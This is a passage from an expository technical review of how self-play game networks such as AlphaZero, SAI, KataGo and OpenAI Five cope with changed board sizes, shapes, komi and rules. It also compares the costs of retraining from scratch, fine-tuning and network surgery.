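The 13×13 network was about as good on the 9×9 board as the network trained there, since the gap of 5 percentage points is within the margin of error for 162 games. The 9×9 network got steadily weaker on boards larger than 10×10. On the 13×13 board it scored 20 points lower than the network trained there, a gap of about 160 Elo. So moving to a smaller board was easier here than moving to a larger one, the opposite of what Soemers and colleagues seemed to find. This also makes it unlikely that moving from 13×13 to 11×11 Hex is hard in itself, despite their score of 0%.

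The last row of the table comes from a test of which output caused the problem. Gao and colleagues kept the network's policy but replaced its move values with MoHex's older pattern-based playouts. This made the program stronger on the three largest boards. The policy learned on 9×9 still helped choose which moves to consider on 13×13, but the value estimates were worse than the playouts. That fits the problems of adding up over the board and of longer games, which affect the value more than the policy. MoHex's playouts may also have had an advantage because they had been trained mostly on 13×13 games.

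Fujita's experiments are closer to AlphaZero, because the networks learned by self-play. Each network trained for 1,000 iterations, with the same number of games per iteration on the small and large versions of a game. The table gives Elo ratings from tournaments on each board. "Plain search" is a tree search without a network that runs 400 simulations, using random moves to play each one to the end of the game.

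| Board | AlphaViT trained on this board | AlphaViT trained on the other size | Cost of the change | Plain search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connect 4, standard | 1,846 | 1,202 | 644 | 1,516 |
| Connect 4, 5×4 | 1,751 | 1,517 | 234 | 1,563 |
| Gomoku, 9×9 | 1,966 | 1,553 | 413 | 1,161 |
| Gomoku, 6×6 | 1,764 | 1,645 | 119 | 1,680 |
| Othello, 8×8 | 2,017 | 1,482 | 535 | 1,373 |
| Othello, 6×6 | 1,963 | 1,819 | 144 | 1,579 |

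Networks moved to the larger board were rated 413 to 644 points below the network trained on that board, which corresponds to an expected score of roughly 2% to 8% against it. Networks moved to the smaller board were rated 119 to 234 points below the one trained there, for an expected score of roughly 21% to 34%. In standard Connect 4, the network from the 5×4 board was weaker than plain search, so using it probably made the search worse.

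Some of this asymmetry could come from the experimental setup. Only 731 points separate AlphaZero from a random player on the 5×4 Connect 4 board, compared with 1,358 on the standard board, so a network has fewer points to lose on the small one. This doesn't explain Othello, where the two ranges are almost equal, but in Othello and Gomoku the large-board networks used twice as many simulations per move in training. At least one of these explanations could therefore apply in each game. Still, the small-board networks were not poorly trained, since all three were within about 70 points of AlphaZero on their own boards.

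I think moving to a smaller board is usually easier than moving to a larger one when both networks have trained properly. A large board has corners, edges and open space, while a small one has hardly any open space, so training on the large board covers more of what play on the small one requires. If so, the high scores that Soemers and colleagues found for moves to larger boards mostly reflect weak specialists.

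Training on more games did not make AlphaViT better at handling new board sizes. Fujita also trained one network on the large boards of all three games. Its rating on the 6×6 Othello board was 1,090, more than 700 points below that of the network trained only on 8×8 Othello. Starting from small-board weights was more useful when training continued on the large board. This helped throughout training in Gomoku and mainly early in training in Othello, but made little difference in Connect 4.

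### Training on small boards to play on large ones

Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv describe three attempts before AlphaGo to learn on a small board and play on a larger one. In 2007, Wu and Baldi trained a network on amateur 9×9 Go games and found that its choices correlated surprisingly well with professional play on 19×19. Schaul and Schmidhuber's 2009 network learned Go-like games on small boards and reached the level of human beginners on 15×15. A year later, Gauci and Stanley used solutions for 5×5 Go to speed up training on 7×7. The first system learned from records of human games and the other two trained against a fixed opponent, so none learned by self-play.

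ScalableAlphaZero trained by self-play on a single GPU, for three days on Othello boards from 5×5 to 8×8 and for two and a half days on Gomoku boards from 5×5 to 9×9. Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv then tested it on larger boards against a greedy player, which picks moves by a handwritten rule. It scored 85% in 16×16 Othello and 80% in 17×17 Gomoku. The same network trained for three days directly on those large boards scored only 32% and 34%.

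This last comparison is useful because both networks have the same design. But it has the same limitation as the results of Soemers and colleagues, because three days allows far fewer games on a large board. It shows that a short period of training is more effective on small boards, but not that a network trained on them would match one trained on the large board for as long as it needed.

Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv gave an AlphaZero-style opponent about ten times as much training on the large boards. ScalableAlphaZero scored 54% against it in 16×16 Othello, 84% in 20×20 Othello and 100% in Gomoku on both 17×17 and 19×19. The opponent was their own version of AlphaZero, which had a shallower network than the original because their computing power was limited. In 19×19 Gomoku this opponent lost to every player they tried, and even the crude patch player scored 95% against it. The perfect score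 there is therefore very weak evidence of ScalableAlphaZero's strength. The 54% in 16×16 Othello is more informative, because the opponent easily beat the weaker versions of the program in that game.

ScalableAlphaZero was also tested on Go. After three days of training on boards up to 9×9, it won about 77.5% of its games on a 15×15 board against an opponent that had trained on that size for ten days. But it also won about 68% on 9×9, a size it had trained on, against an opponent that had trained there for 20 days. Because it was already ahead on a familiar board, most of its lead on 15×15 can't be credited to transfer.

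Unlike the systems in the other experiments, ScalableAlphaZero trained on a mix of board sizes. This may have discouraged it from relying on features of any particular board, though Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv did not test a version trained on a single small size. They also enlarged one type of Othello position to boards of up to 350×350 and found that the network's internal numbers almost always distinguished a good corner move from a bad one. This is much easier than playing a game.

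### Changing the shape

To test changes of shape, Soemers and colleagues trained networks to play Breakthrough on square boards and on hexagonal boards with hexagonal cells. The networks could run on either shape, but hardly any of their skill carried over from one to the other. Across all 18 pairings between a square and a hexagonal board, the best score without further training on the new board was 2.67%.

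The way the program stores a hexagonal board probably explains much of this. A hexagonal board with five cells per side has nine cells in its longest row, but it takes up 9 rows and 17 columns in the networks' input, so neighbouring cells in the same row must be two columns apart, with a blank between them. A 3×3 filter centred on one cell covers the diagonal neighbours but misses those to its left and right. A pattern that matched two pieces side by side on the square board now matches something else or nothing, at every point and not just near the edge. The pawns' possible moves also change with the cells.

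Results from Pentalath, a five-in-a-row game with captures, support this explanation. One variant uses a full hexagonal board and the other uses half of one, so the outline changes but each cell keeps the same arrangement of neighbours. The network from the full board scored 26.67% on the half board, and the network from the half board scored 18% on the full one. These are clear losses, but far less severe than the collapse in Breakthrough. The comparison is only suggestive because the games differ in other ways.

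Even in Breakthrough, the old weights were of some use as a starting point. After fine-tuning, the networks moved between square and hexagonal boards scored between 41% and 95.33% against the specialists, and all nine moved from a hexagonal board to a square one scored above 50%.

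## Changing the scoring or the rules

Unlike a new board size, a new rule can leave the network's input unchanged and still reverse the correct evaluation of a position. The simplest case in Go is a change in komi.

### One position with two winners

In the earlier example, Black finishes 5 points ahead on the board, so White wins at a komi of 7.5 and Black wins at 0.5. AlphaGo Zero's network must give the final position the same value in both cases. If it was trained at 7.5, that value will be close to −1 with Black to move. At a komi of 0.5 the correct value is +1, so the error is about as large as it can be.

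Training at both komi values would not help unless the network's input or output also changed. If half of the training games used each komi, the result z for this position would be −1 half the time and +1 the other half. The average penalty for an output v would then be

½(−1 − v)² + ½(1 − v)² = 1 + v²

This is smallest at v = 0, so the network would learn to rate a decided game as even. One solution is to include the komi in the input, as KataGo does. Another is to have the network output something that doesn't depend on the komi, such as the expected lead on the board.

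Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, took the second approach. Their program is a modified version of Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero. Its network replaces the single value with two numbers, α and β, and the program calculates the probability that the player to move will win as

1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k)))

- α is the player's expected lead on the board, before komi.
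- k is the komi from that player's point of view, so a komi of 7.5 gives k = 7.5 for White and k = −7.5 for Black.
- β measures how certain the lead is. It is low early in the game and high near the end.

In the example, α is 5 for Black. With β = 1, the formula gives Black an 8% chance of winning at a komi of 7.5 and a 99% chance at 0.5. The network's outputs are the same in both cases. Only k changes, and AlphaGo Zero's network has no equivalent number to edit.

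Training α and β is difficult because each game supplies only a win or a loss at one komi, and results at a single komi aren't enough to determine both values. Suppose that a player wins 88% of games from some position. Then β(α + k) is about 2, which could mean a lead of 2 points after komi with β = 1, or a lead of 20 points with β = 0.1. If the komi then moved 5 points against that player, their chance of winning would be 5% in the first case and 82% in the second.

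Morandin and colleagues therefore made the program play from the same positions at different komi values. Every position in a training game had a 2% chance of starting a new game, called a branch, with the komi reset to the network's estimate of the lead. Both sides then had roughly equal chances, so the result was a good test of the estimate. About a third of the training games were branches, and the complete games also used a range of komi values. SAI's flexibility comes from these training games as much as from the formula. In earlier tests on a 7×7 board, the program did not learn accurate values of α and β without branches. The first paper on the program, *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), also describes branches as a key point, and reports that the network's estimates at the standard komi were compatible with Leela Zero's.

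On a 9×9 board, Morandin and colleagues tested three strong SAI networks with the komi shifted against them. The opponents included the same networks without the disadvantage and a weaker SAI network, which the team judged to be better than a strong amateur but below professional level. The numbers are average win percentages, with each side playing both colours.

| Points of disadvantage | Against itself | Against the weaker network |
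| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 49 | 97 |
| 2 | 23 | 94 |
| 4 | 15 | 84 |
| 6 | 6 | 64 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |

A few points of komi would decide every game between two perfect players, so the score against an equal opponent should fall steeply. The falling scores are therefore not evidence of brittleness. The results against the weaker network are more impressive, since SAI still won most games with a 6-point disadvantage. But the opponents did not include specialists trained at each komi, so the matches don't show whether covering many komi values made SAI weaker.

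### Why handicap games go badly

A network trained only on wins and losses has trouble when one side is far ahead, because almost every move then has nearly the same value. In SAI's formula with β = 1, a move that wastes one point and cuts the player's lead after komi from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the chance of winning from 62% to 38%, a difference the search can easily detect. If the lead drops from 10.5 to 9.5, the chance of winning falls by only about 0.005 percentage points. Errors in the network's estimate are likely to be much larger, so the ranking of the moves is mostly noise.

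The same thing happens to a player who is 10 points behind, which is roughly where White stands at the start of a handicap game. To win, White has to keep the game close until the weaker player makes mistakes. But if every move seems to lose, a move that gives away another five points scores about the same in the search as one that keeps the game close. Self-play makes this worse because the network trains only on games between equally strong sides, so it greatly underestimates White's chances against a player who needs a handicap.

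A program that is far ahead also wastes points. Morandin and colleagues cite AlphaGo's published games, in which it sometimes played inferior endgame moves. These moves do no harm when a win by half a point counts the same as a win by 30. They would be mistakes in a tournament that rewarded larger margins, even with the same rules for placing and capturing stones.

SAI can reduce the problem by averaging the chance of winning over a range of imaginary komi values, from the real one towards the one that would make the game even. Moves differ more in their chance of winning when the game is close to even. At the most extreme setting, the program treats every position as balanced and tries to gain every point. When the strong networks played White against the weaker one, this setting raised their average score from 7.5 points to about 31. Against equal opponents, similar settings made them lose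 more often, because they took unnecessary risks when ahead and overestimated their chances when behind. Using these settings only when the estimated chance of winning was above 50% or 70% prevented many of the extra losses.

Unlike a change in komi, two extra black stones create an opening position that never occurs in a normal game. At a komi of 0.5, the strong networks playing White were about even with the weaker network. With two black handicap stones at the same komi, they won only one game, and the match was roughly even again only at a komi of 10.5. Two stones are a very large handicap on a 9×9 board, so the unfamiliar opening may not explain the losses.

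### Positions that the old game never reached

The more general cause of these failures is that self-play trains a network on a particular set of positions. Let d(s) be the fraction of training positions that are position s, and l(s) the network's loss there. Training reduces the average

Σ d(s) · l(s)

A position that never occurs has d(s) = 0, so an error in evaluating it doesn't add to the training loss. The network may still evaluate it well, because the same patterns appear in many positions, but training doesn't guarantee this. The set of positions that occur also narrows as the program improves. Once both sides stop making a certain mistake, the positions that follow from it disappear from the recent games on which the network trains. If a new rule then turns that mistake into a good move, the network has to evaluate positions it hasn't trained on for a long time.

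Rule changes can produce unfamiliar positions, change the correct evaluation of familiar ones, or do both. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) examines nine altered versions of chess that illustrate the difference. In one of them, neither side may castle (a special move that brings the king to safety). AlphaZero's chess input already has grids that show whether each side may still castle, so a programmer could set them all to zero. The network would then receive a legal chess position in which both sides have lost the right to castle. The evaluation it learned should still apply in principle, but in normal games castling rights disappear only after a king or rook has moved or a rook has been captured, so an opening position with every piece at home and no castling rights would be new to the network.

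In another of the nine variants, a player who forces stalemate wins. Stalemate, in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, is a draw in normal chess. Many of the relevant endgames would resemble those in the old network's training data, but the network would rate some of them as drawn when they are now winning. The input grids could not represent the rule change.

A third variant allows pawns to move only one square at a time. Tomašev and colleagues show a game in which Black moves a knight to a square where, in normal chess, a white pawn could attack both of Black's knights at once by advancing two squares. Under the new rule, the pawn can't get there in one move, so the knight is safe. A policy trained on normal chess would likely give the knight move a low probability because of a threat that no longer exists.

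*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* gives direct evidence that gaps in the training positions matter even when the rules stay the same. It describes a network trained to copy the moves of the chess program Stockfish from about 528 million positions. Before training, its developers removed some 2.5 million positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens. The trained network chose the same move as Stockfish in 56% of ordinary test positions, but in only 30% of those with more pieces of one type than a player starts with. Nearly all its moves in the latter positions were still legal.

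Some of that gap may not come from the missing training data, because positions with extra queens occur late in the game and may differ in difficulty. On puzzles with a single correct answer, the network matched Stockfish's first choice 70.5% of the time in ordinary positions and 67.7% in the kinds excluded from training. It apparently handled the unfamiliar pieces well when one move was clearly best.

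Tan and Motani's experiment with moving the blocked square in their 7×7 game is a cleaner test because only the training positions varied, while the program and the rules stayed the same. The original version won 28% of its games as first player across all 49 block positions. A version trained with the block in either of two places won 62%, and one trained with three places won 90%. All versions used 100 simulations per move.

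The version with two training positions also won all 100 games with the block one square diagonally from the centre, where the original had lost all 100. So did the version with three, but that result is less informative because the program also trained on reflections of every position, and a reflection of the third block position puts the block on the test square. Even counting reflections, that version trained on only about seven of the 49 positions, so most of its 90% must come from applying what it had learned to new positions.

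### What the search repairs

Updating the rules in the search can be enough when the change matters only in the last few moves of a game. If a newly legal move wins at once, a single simulation that tries it will return +1, and the search will quickly concentrate on it. But the old policy may keep the search from trying the move at all.

Consider a position with two moves that matter. The policy gives 0.5 to the move that was best under the old rules and 0.001 to the one that is best under the new rules. We can ignore the other moves, set the constant c to 1.5 and give unvisited moves a value of 0, as AlphaGo Zero does. After N simulations, all of them spent on the favoured move, the selection formula gives these totals:

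- Favoured move: Q + 1.5 × 0.5 × √N / (1 + N)
- Neglected move: 0 + 1.5 × 0.001 × √N

The search first tries the neglected move when its total exceeds the favoured move's. If the favoured move's average value Q is 0, √N cancels out and the condition becomes 1 + N > 500, which takes about 500 simulations. If the network overvalues the favoured move at 0.2, 0.0015 × √N has to exceed 0.2 plus a small remainder, which takes about 19,000 simulations.

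| Value of the favoured move | Simulations before the search tries the neglected move |
| --- | --- |
| −0.05 | 125 |
| 0 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 19,000 |
| 0.4 | 72,000 |

With AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations per move, or the 800 that Soemers and colleagues used, a program would try the neglected move if it rated the favoured move at 0, but not at 0.2. The number of simulations needed grows roughly with the square of the overvaluation, so doubling the error from 0.2 to 0.4 almost quadruples it. If the network undervalues the favoured move, the search tries other moves much sooner. The most damaging errors are therefore in positions where a move that used to be good has become bad but the network still rates it highly.

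The problem is worse deeper in the tree, where each position gets only a fraction of the simulations. Trying a move once may not reveal how good it is, because unless the game ends there, the search still gets its estimate from the old network. A move that wins immediately is easy to discover, but one that needs five accurate follow-up moves may get a low estimate on its first visit and few visits after that.

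This fits Tan and Motani's results. Ten times as many simulations greatly improved the original program's overall score, but it still lost all 100 games with the block next to the centre. More search also helps only gradually when the rules haven't changed. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, sometimes evaluates equivalent chess positions differently, and that more search made it more consistent, "but slowly".

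Further training under the new rules has an advantage over a longer search, because the program adds random noise to the policy during self-play but normally not in a match. With 30 legal moves and a noise weight of one quarter, an average share of the noise would raise the neglected move's probability from 0.001 to about 0.009. The search would then try it after about 300 simulations, even with the favoured move at 0.2. If the move did well, the next version of the policy would give it a higher probability.

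MuZero would gain less from extra simulations, since its learned model would still follow the old rules. If a neglected move now won the game, the model could continue as if the game were not over, and no simulation would reach the true result. Tan and Motani suggest that the learned model might help MuZero cope when its training is less varied, but they did not test this. The model learns from the same games as the policy and value, so there is little reason to expect it to be more reliable after a rule change.

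### Rule changes in the transfer experiments

Soemers and colleagues also had networks play games with different rules, using the same 20 hours of training and the updated search described earlier. Without further training, most of these networks lost nearly every game. In six games where players try to complete a line of pieces, they tested each game's network on the other five, and it scored below 5% in 27 of the 30 pairings. In the three exceptions, networks trained on other games played Connect6, which requires six in a row on a 19×19 board. The best score was 36.67%, by a network trained on 9×9 Gomoku. These scores may be higher only because the Connect6 specialist was weak, as with other large boards.

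A smaller rule change produced better scores. Broken Line is a game in which only diagonal lines count. On the 9×9 board, Soemers and colleagues moved one network from the version that requires five in a row to the one that requires six, and another in the opposite direction. They scored 49.67% and 47.17% respectively, so neither was clearly weaker than the specialist. However, draws counted as half a win, and many of these games were probably drawn. Even after fine-tuning, every score on this board was between 49% and 51%.

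The result is still informative, because networks from the smaller hexagonal boards lost almost every game against the same two specialists before fine-tuning. The networks from the neighbouring rule didn't lose, so they had at least learned to block the opponent's lines. On the hexagonal boards, where the required length changed from three to four or from four to three, the scores were only 5.67% and 19.33%, perhaps because one extra piece matters more when the line is short.

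The most striking success was a network trained on minishogi, a 5×5 version of shogi, which scored 97% in full shogi. The two games share most of their pieces, and both let players put captured pieces back on the board, so a network could plausibly learn the value of the pieces on the small board and use this knowledge on the large one. But its opponent was the same weak shogi specialist that had trouble with the Hasami Shogi network. When the shogi network was transferred to minishogi, it lost all 300 games.

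The results after fine-tuning also make the 97% less impressive. Another 20 hours of training on full shogi lowered the minishogi network's score against the same specialist to 86.67%. When Soemers and colleagues widened the network's layers to match the specialist's before this training, it scored 65.33%. If extra training on the target game can lower a network's score, differences between individual training runs must be large.

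#### When the old weights get in the way

The worst results came from moving networks from Diagonal Hex to standard Hex. Both games have the same stones and possible moves, so the networks' inputs and outputs matched perfectly. But different neighbours count as connected, so a connected chain in one game may be a row of isolated stones in the other. Without further training, the networks scored 0% in all 25 pairings with a Hex board of up to 13×13, including reversed Hex. On the 19×19 board, they scored between 9% and 28%.

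Fine-tuning often failed to fix this. Of the 30 fine-tuned networks, 13 scored 41% or less against specialists trained from random weights. Soemers and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the layers adjusted to match the specialist's width. The networks for the two games already had the same number of weights, so this was in effect a second run of the same experiment. Again, 13 of the 30 networks scored 41% or less, but some were different networks. The table gives some of the scores for standard Hex, in percent.

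| Trained on Diagonal Hex | Fine-tuned on Hex | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7×7 | 11×11 | 15 | 56 |
| 7×7 | 13×13 | 99 | 100 |
| 11×11 | 11×11 | 6 | 42 |
| 13×13 | 11×11 | 5 | 8 |
| 13×13 | 13×13 | 0 | 0 |
| 19×19 | 13×13 | 0 | 0 |
| 19×19 | 19×19 | 45 | 11 |

A single score of 15% or 45% is therefore not reliable, but the complete failures on the 13×13 board are reliable because they happened in both runs. The networks from large Diagonal Hex boards trained for 20 hours on 13×13 Hex and did not win a single game against the 13×13 Hex specialist, even though the specialist was weak.

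Soemers and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The rules for connecting stones may differ too much for what the network learned earlier to be useful, or the distribution of results may be the problem, because draws are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex. A network trained mostly on drawn games would learn to output values near 0 for every position, and those values would give the search almost no guidance when training on Hex began.

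The difference in rules can't be the whole explanation, because networks from the 7×7 and 9×9 Diagonal Hex boards reached 99% to 100% on 13×13 Hex under the same rule change. The networks that failed completely all came from the two largest boards. This would fit the second explanation if draws were more common on large boards, but Soemers and colleagues don't say which versions had many draws. The networks for the large boards had also completed less training.

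Another possibility, based on the search calculation, is that a network that gives high probabilities to the wrong moves keeps repeating its mistakes. Its searches leave few simulations for the right moves, so the results it then trains on may largely repeat those mistakes, whereas an untrained network gives every move a similar probability and its early searches try many different moves. Soemers and colleagues tested a remedy by resetting the final layers before fine-tuning, which makes the first moves more random. Across variants of the same game, this made little difference overall. One network moved from reversed 11×11 Hex to standard 19×19 Hex improved from 21.67% to 84%, but the repeated runs differed so much that this could be luck. They did not test resetting for transfer from Diagonal Hex to standard Hex.

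Rule changes did not usually lead to this kind of negative transfer. Among the six line games, 23 of the 30 fine-tuned networks scored above 50%, and the lowest score was 43%. The Gomoku network's score in Connect6 rose from 36.67% to 95% with fine-tuning, though it again had twice as much total training as the specialist.

### Nine new versions of chess

Tomašev and colleagues wanted to find out which changes would make chess more interesting. One of them was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, who had publicly promoted the version without castling. They kept the board, the pieces and the starting position, and changed one rule at a time:

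- Two variants ban castling, either for the whole game or for the first ten moves.
- Five change how pawns move. Pawns can advance only one square at a time, advance two squares from anywhere, advance two squares from their second or third rank, step backwards, or step sideways.
- One makes stalemate a win.
- One lets players capture their own pieces.

Normal chess and each of the variants had a separate AlphaZero network, trained from random weights with the same settings. Each network then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. In every version, draws were more common at the slower speed. At one minute per move, White scored 50.8% in normal chess and 54.0% in the version where pawns can always advance two squares. White scored between 50.1% and 51.3% in the other variants, so most of the rule changes left the balance between the two sides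 almost the same.

The programs' play changed more than would be expected from these numbers. They used the newly legal moves in a large share of games, often several times. Estimated piece values differed between the variants, and the same opening could lead to very different results under different rules. Even a rule change that takes one sentence to describe would therefore leave a network trained on normal chess with inaccurate piece values and opening preferences.

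The study is good evidence that the training method can handle altered rules without special adjustments. It doesn't show that retraining from scratch was necessary, because Tomašev and colleagues report no comparison with reusing the normal chess network. One could measure brittleness by giving that network a search that follows the new rule and having it play against the network trained on that rule. The normal network might be slightly weaker when castling is banned in the first ten moves and much weaker when pawns can always advance two squares.

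The strength of the new networks is also uncertain, because a variant that nobody has played seriously has no established opponent to test them against. Tomašev and colleagues relied on Kramnik's assessment of the games and, because the rule changes were small, assumed the networks were about equally strong. They acknowledge that some variants might have benefited from different training settings, since game length and the number of legal moves varied.

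### A chess network without search

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* tests a chess network on altered games without retraining it. The network plays without any search, so the results show what it can do on its own. Nothing in the program prevents it from choosing an illegal move.

In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Only the rating gaps between players are directly comparable across the two tournaments. The network was 115 Elo points above Stockfish's level 2 in standard chess and 124 points below it in Chess960, a drop of about 240 points. Its drop relative to each of the other four levels was similar.

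This may understate the effect of shuffling the pieces. To vary the Chess960 games, the researchers had full-strength Stockfish play the first ten moves for each side, so the network did not play the most unfamiliar part of the game. In a separate test where it played from the starting positions, 96% of its moves were legal and 23% matched Stockfish's first choice. The low match rate is hard to interpret because there are usually several good moves at the start of a game.

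Horde changes the game much more. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them, while White still has to checkmate Black's king. The network's input can describe this position but doesn't indicate that Black's goal is different. About 96% of the network's moves were legal, so what it had learned about how pieces move carried over well, but its strategy didn't. It finished last in the tournament, 127 points below the weakest version of Fairy-Stockfish, a program that supports chess variants. On Lichess, its rating was 1,178 in Horde and 1,550 in standard chess.

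The network did worse as White in Horde, winning 31 of 250 games compared with 76 of 250 as Black, even though only Black's goal had changed completely. Capturing pieces is usually good in normal chess, and it can also bring Black much closer to winning in Horde. White has to attack with a mass of pawns and no other pieces, which normal chess never requires.

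## The cost of retraining after a change

A network trained from scratch on a variant avoids most of the failures described so far because it has no knowledge of the old game to interfere, but every variant then needs a full training run. The cost of such a run fell so steeply between 2017 and 2026 that reusing an old network no longer always saves money.

### What a full run costs

DeepMind trained the larger of its two AlphaGo Zero networks for 40 days in 2017. Training time alone doesn't show how much computation a system needs, because developers can shorten a run by using more machines. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after eight hours of training, but it used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 more to train the network. A single TPU would need about 4.6 years to do what 5,000 do in eight hours.

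*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 TPU-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, used 2,000 V100 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. Wu's program, KataGo, surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 V100 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years.

KataGo avoided much of this computing by getting more information from the same amount. In AlphaZero, a whole game gives the value output only one result to learn from. Early in its training, KataGo ran 600 simulations on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the others, an average of 225. That allows about 2.7 times as many games as running 600 on every turn. Its network also learned to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, so training could correct its errors at specific places on the board.

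These savings may not carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) argues that the best split of computing power between finishing more games and searching more positions may differ between Go and chess. KataGo also needed little computing power only to reach the strength of ELF OpenGo. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the first run took 513 GPU-days, while KataGo's later, stronger networks took the equivalent of more than 15,000.

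A more recent example is Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board wargame in which players can't see the identities of their opponent's pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ataraxos's main networks were trained by self-play for a week on 16 H100 GPUs. Training another network to predict the hidden pieces took four more days on four GPUs. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, a level that DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, never reached. At 2025 prices, training Ataraxos cost under $8,000 in total, while training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

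Sokota and colleagues also trained separate networks for Barrage, a variant with 8 pieces per player instead of 40. This took 50 GPU-days, compared with 128 for standard Stratego, so it would have cost about $3,000 at the same prices. They also used a smaller network for moves and changed several training settings, so the rules were not the only difference between the two runs.

Another rule change needed no retraining. The website that hosted the match declares a draw after 200 moves without a battle between pieces, but Ataraxos trained with a limit of 100. The network's input shows the fraction of the limit that has passed, so 50 moves without a battle appeared as 0.5 in training and 0.25 in the match. Training with the shorter limit produced a stronger player than training with the real one, perhaps because it discouraged aimless moves.

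Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online strategy game in a week on only four GPUs. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

| Run | Published | Chips | Days | Chip-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero, Go | 2017 | 5,000 TPUs for games | about 3 | 41 |
| ELF OpenGo | 2019 | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 13–14 | 74 |
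| KataGo, first run | 2019 | about 27 V100 GPUs | 19 | 1.4 |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | 2025 | 16 H100 GPUs, then 4 | 7, then 4 | 0.35 |
| Ataraxos, Barrage | 2025 | 4 H100 GPUs, then 1 | 12, then 2 | 0.14 |
| Generals.io program | 2026 | 4 GPUs | 7 | 0.08 |

The last column counts chips rather than calculations, and an H100 does far more calculations per day than a V100. The games also differ in difficulty, so the table shows how much hardware developers had to rent, but not how much more efficient the training methods became.

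It also leaves out the programmers' time. Ataraxos was cheap to train partly because its developers wrote a simulator that performs millions of moves per second, with special code for Stratego's limits on chasing a piece. Straka and colleagues' simulator ran about 78 times as fast as an earlier one on the same processor. Someone has to update this code after a rule change, and if the new version is slow, the added training cost could exceed the savings from reusing the old network.

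### Three ways to respond

A developer whose game has changed can train from scratch, fine-tune the old network, or alter the network so that it fits the new game but initially plays exactly as before. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the third method surgery. In the simplest case, the new network π̂ must satisfy

π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o

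where π is the old network and each side gives the probabilities of the possible actions.

For example, suppose a unit in the old network computes 2x₁ − x₂ and the new game adds a third input, x₃. If the programmer gives x₃ a weight of 0, the unit computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0·x₃, which always equals the old value. Further training can then change the 0 if the new input is useful. A programmer can also widen a layer without changing the network's output, by duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies.

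Surgery preserves the old network's mistakes along with its skill. If surgery were used to add komi as an input to AlphaGo Zero's network, the network would at first evaluate every position as if komi were still 7.5, and it would have to learn from games at other values. Some changes, such as a larger Go board, also prevent the new network from matching the old one exactly, because the programmer has to choose starting weights for the new outputs. Berner and colleagues accepted an approximate match in such cases.

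### OpenAI Five and Rerun

Berner and colleagues developed the surgery technique for OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and the publisher, Valve, regularly changes the rules, the heroes and the map. OpenAI Five learned by self-play, with 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones. It used no tree search, so its results are relevant to training but don't show how much search could compensate for a change.

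While the game changed, OpenAI also altered the network and the training process, and gradually gave the system more information and more actions. The team performed more than twenty surgeries between June 2018 and April 2019, about one every two weeks, and many other attempts failed.

Surgery was most useful just before OpenAI Five's match against OG, the reigning world champions, on 13 April 2019. OpenAI switched to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match, which left no time to train a new network, but OpenAI Five still won 2–0. Adding machines would have sped up training only to a limited extent. In tests of early training, processing eight times as much data per update made learning only about 2.5 times as fast.

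OpenAI then trained a second system, called Rerun, from random weights, using only the final version of the game and the code. Training OpenAI Five had taken 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a full day. Rerun took 150 ± 5, about a fifth as much, and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. That corresponds to a lead of more than 670 Elo points, and Rerun was still improving when OpenAI stopped the run. (The paper says that Rerun took two months, but the dates it gives, 18 May to 12 June 2019, cover less than four weeks.)

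If OpenAI had needed only one player for the final version, training from scratch on that version would have been much better. But the team didn't know in advance what the final version would look like, and it needed a strong player throughout the project to test each change. Twenty fresh runs, each using as much compute as Rerun, would have taken 3,000 petaflop/s-days, almost four times what OpenAI Five used. Berner and colleagues estimate that the project would have lasted 40 months instead of 10, though they would probably have made fewer changes. OpenAI Five's entire training used about as much compute as five fresh runs, so surgery used less compute than retraining if the team needed more than about five up-to-date players.

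The result doesn't prove that surgery made OpenAI Five weaker. Rerun had better settings from the start because the team had spent ten months finding them, while OpenAI Five did much of its training with settings the team later abandoned. A cleaner test would train two networks with the same settings, one on a series of game versions and the other only on the last version.

### Why a fresh start can end up stronger

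Researchers use the term loss of plasticity for a decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. One possible cause is that some of the network's units become inactive. Many networks, including AlphaGo Zero's, use units that output max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If training pushes x below zero for every position, the unit always outputs 0, and small changes to its weights don't affect the network's play. Training then has no signal for adjusting those weights, so the unit stays inactive unless changes in earlier layers revive it. In a network with random weights, by contrast, most units respond to some positions.

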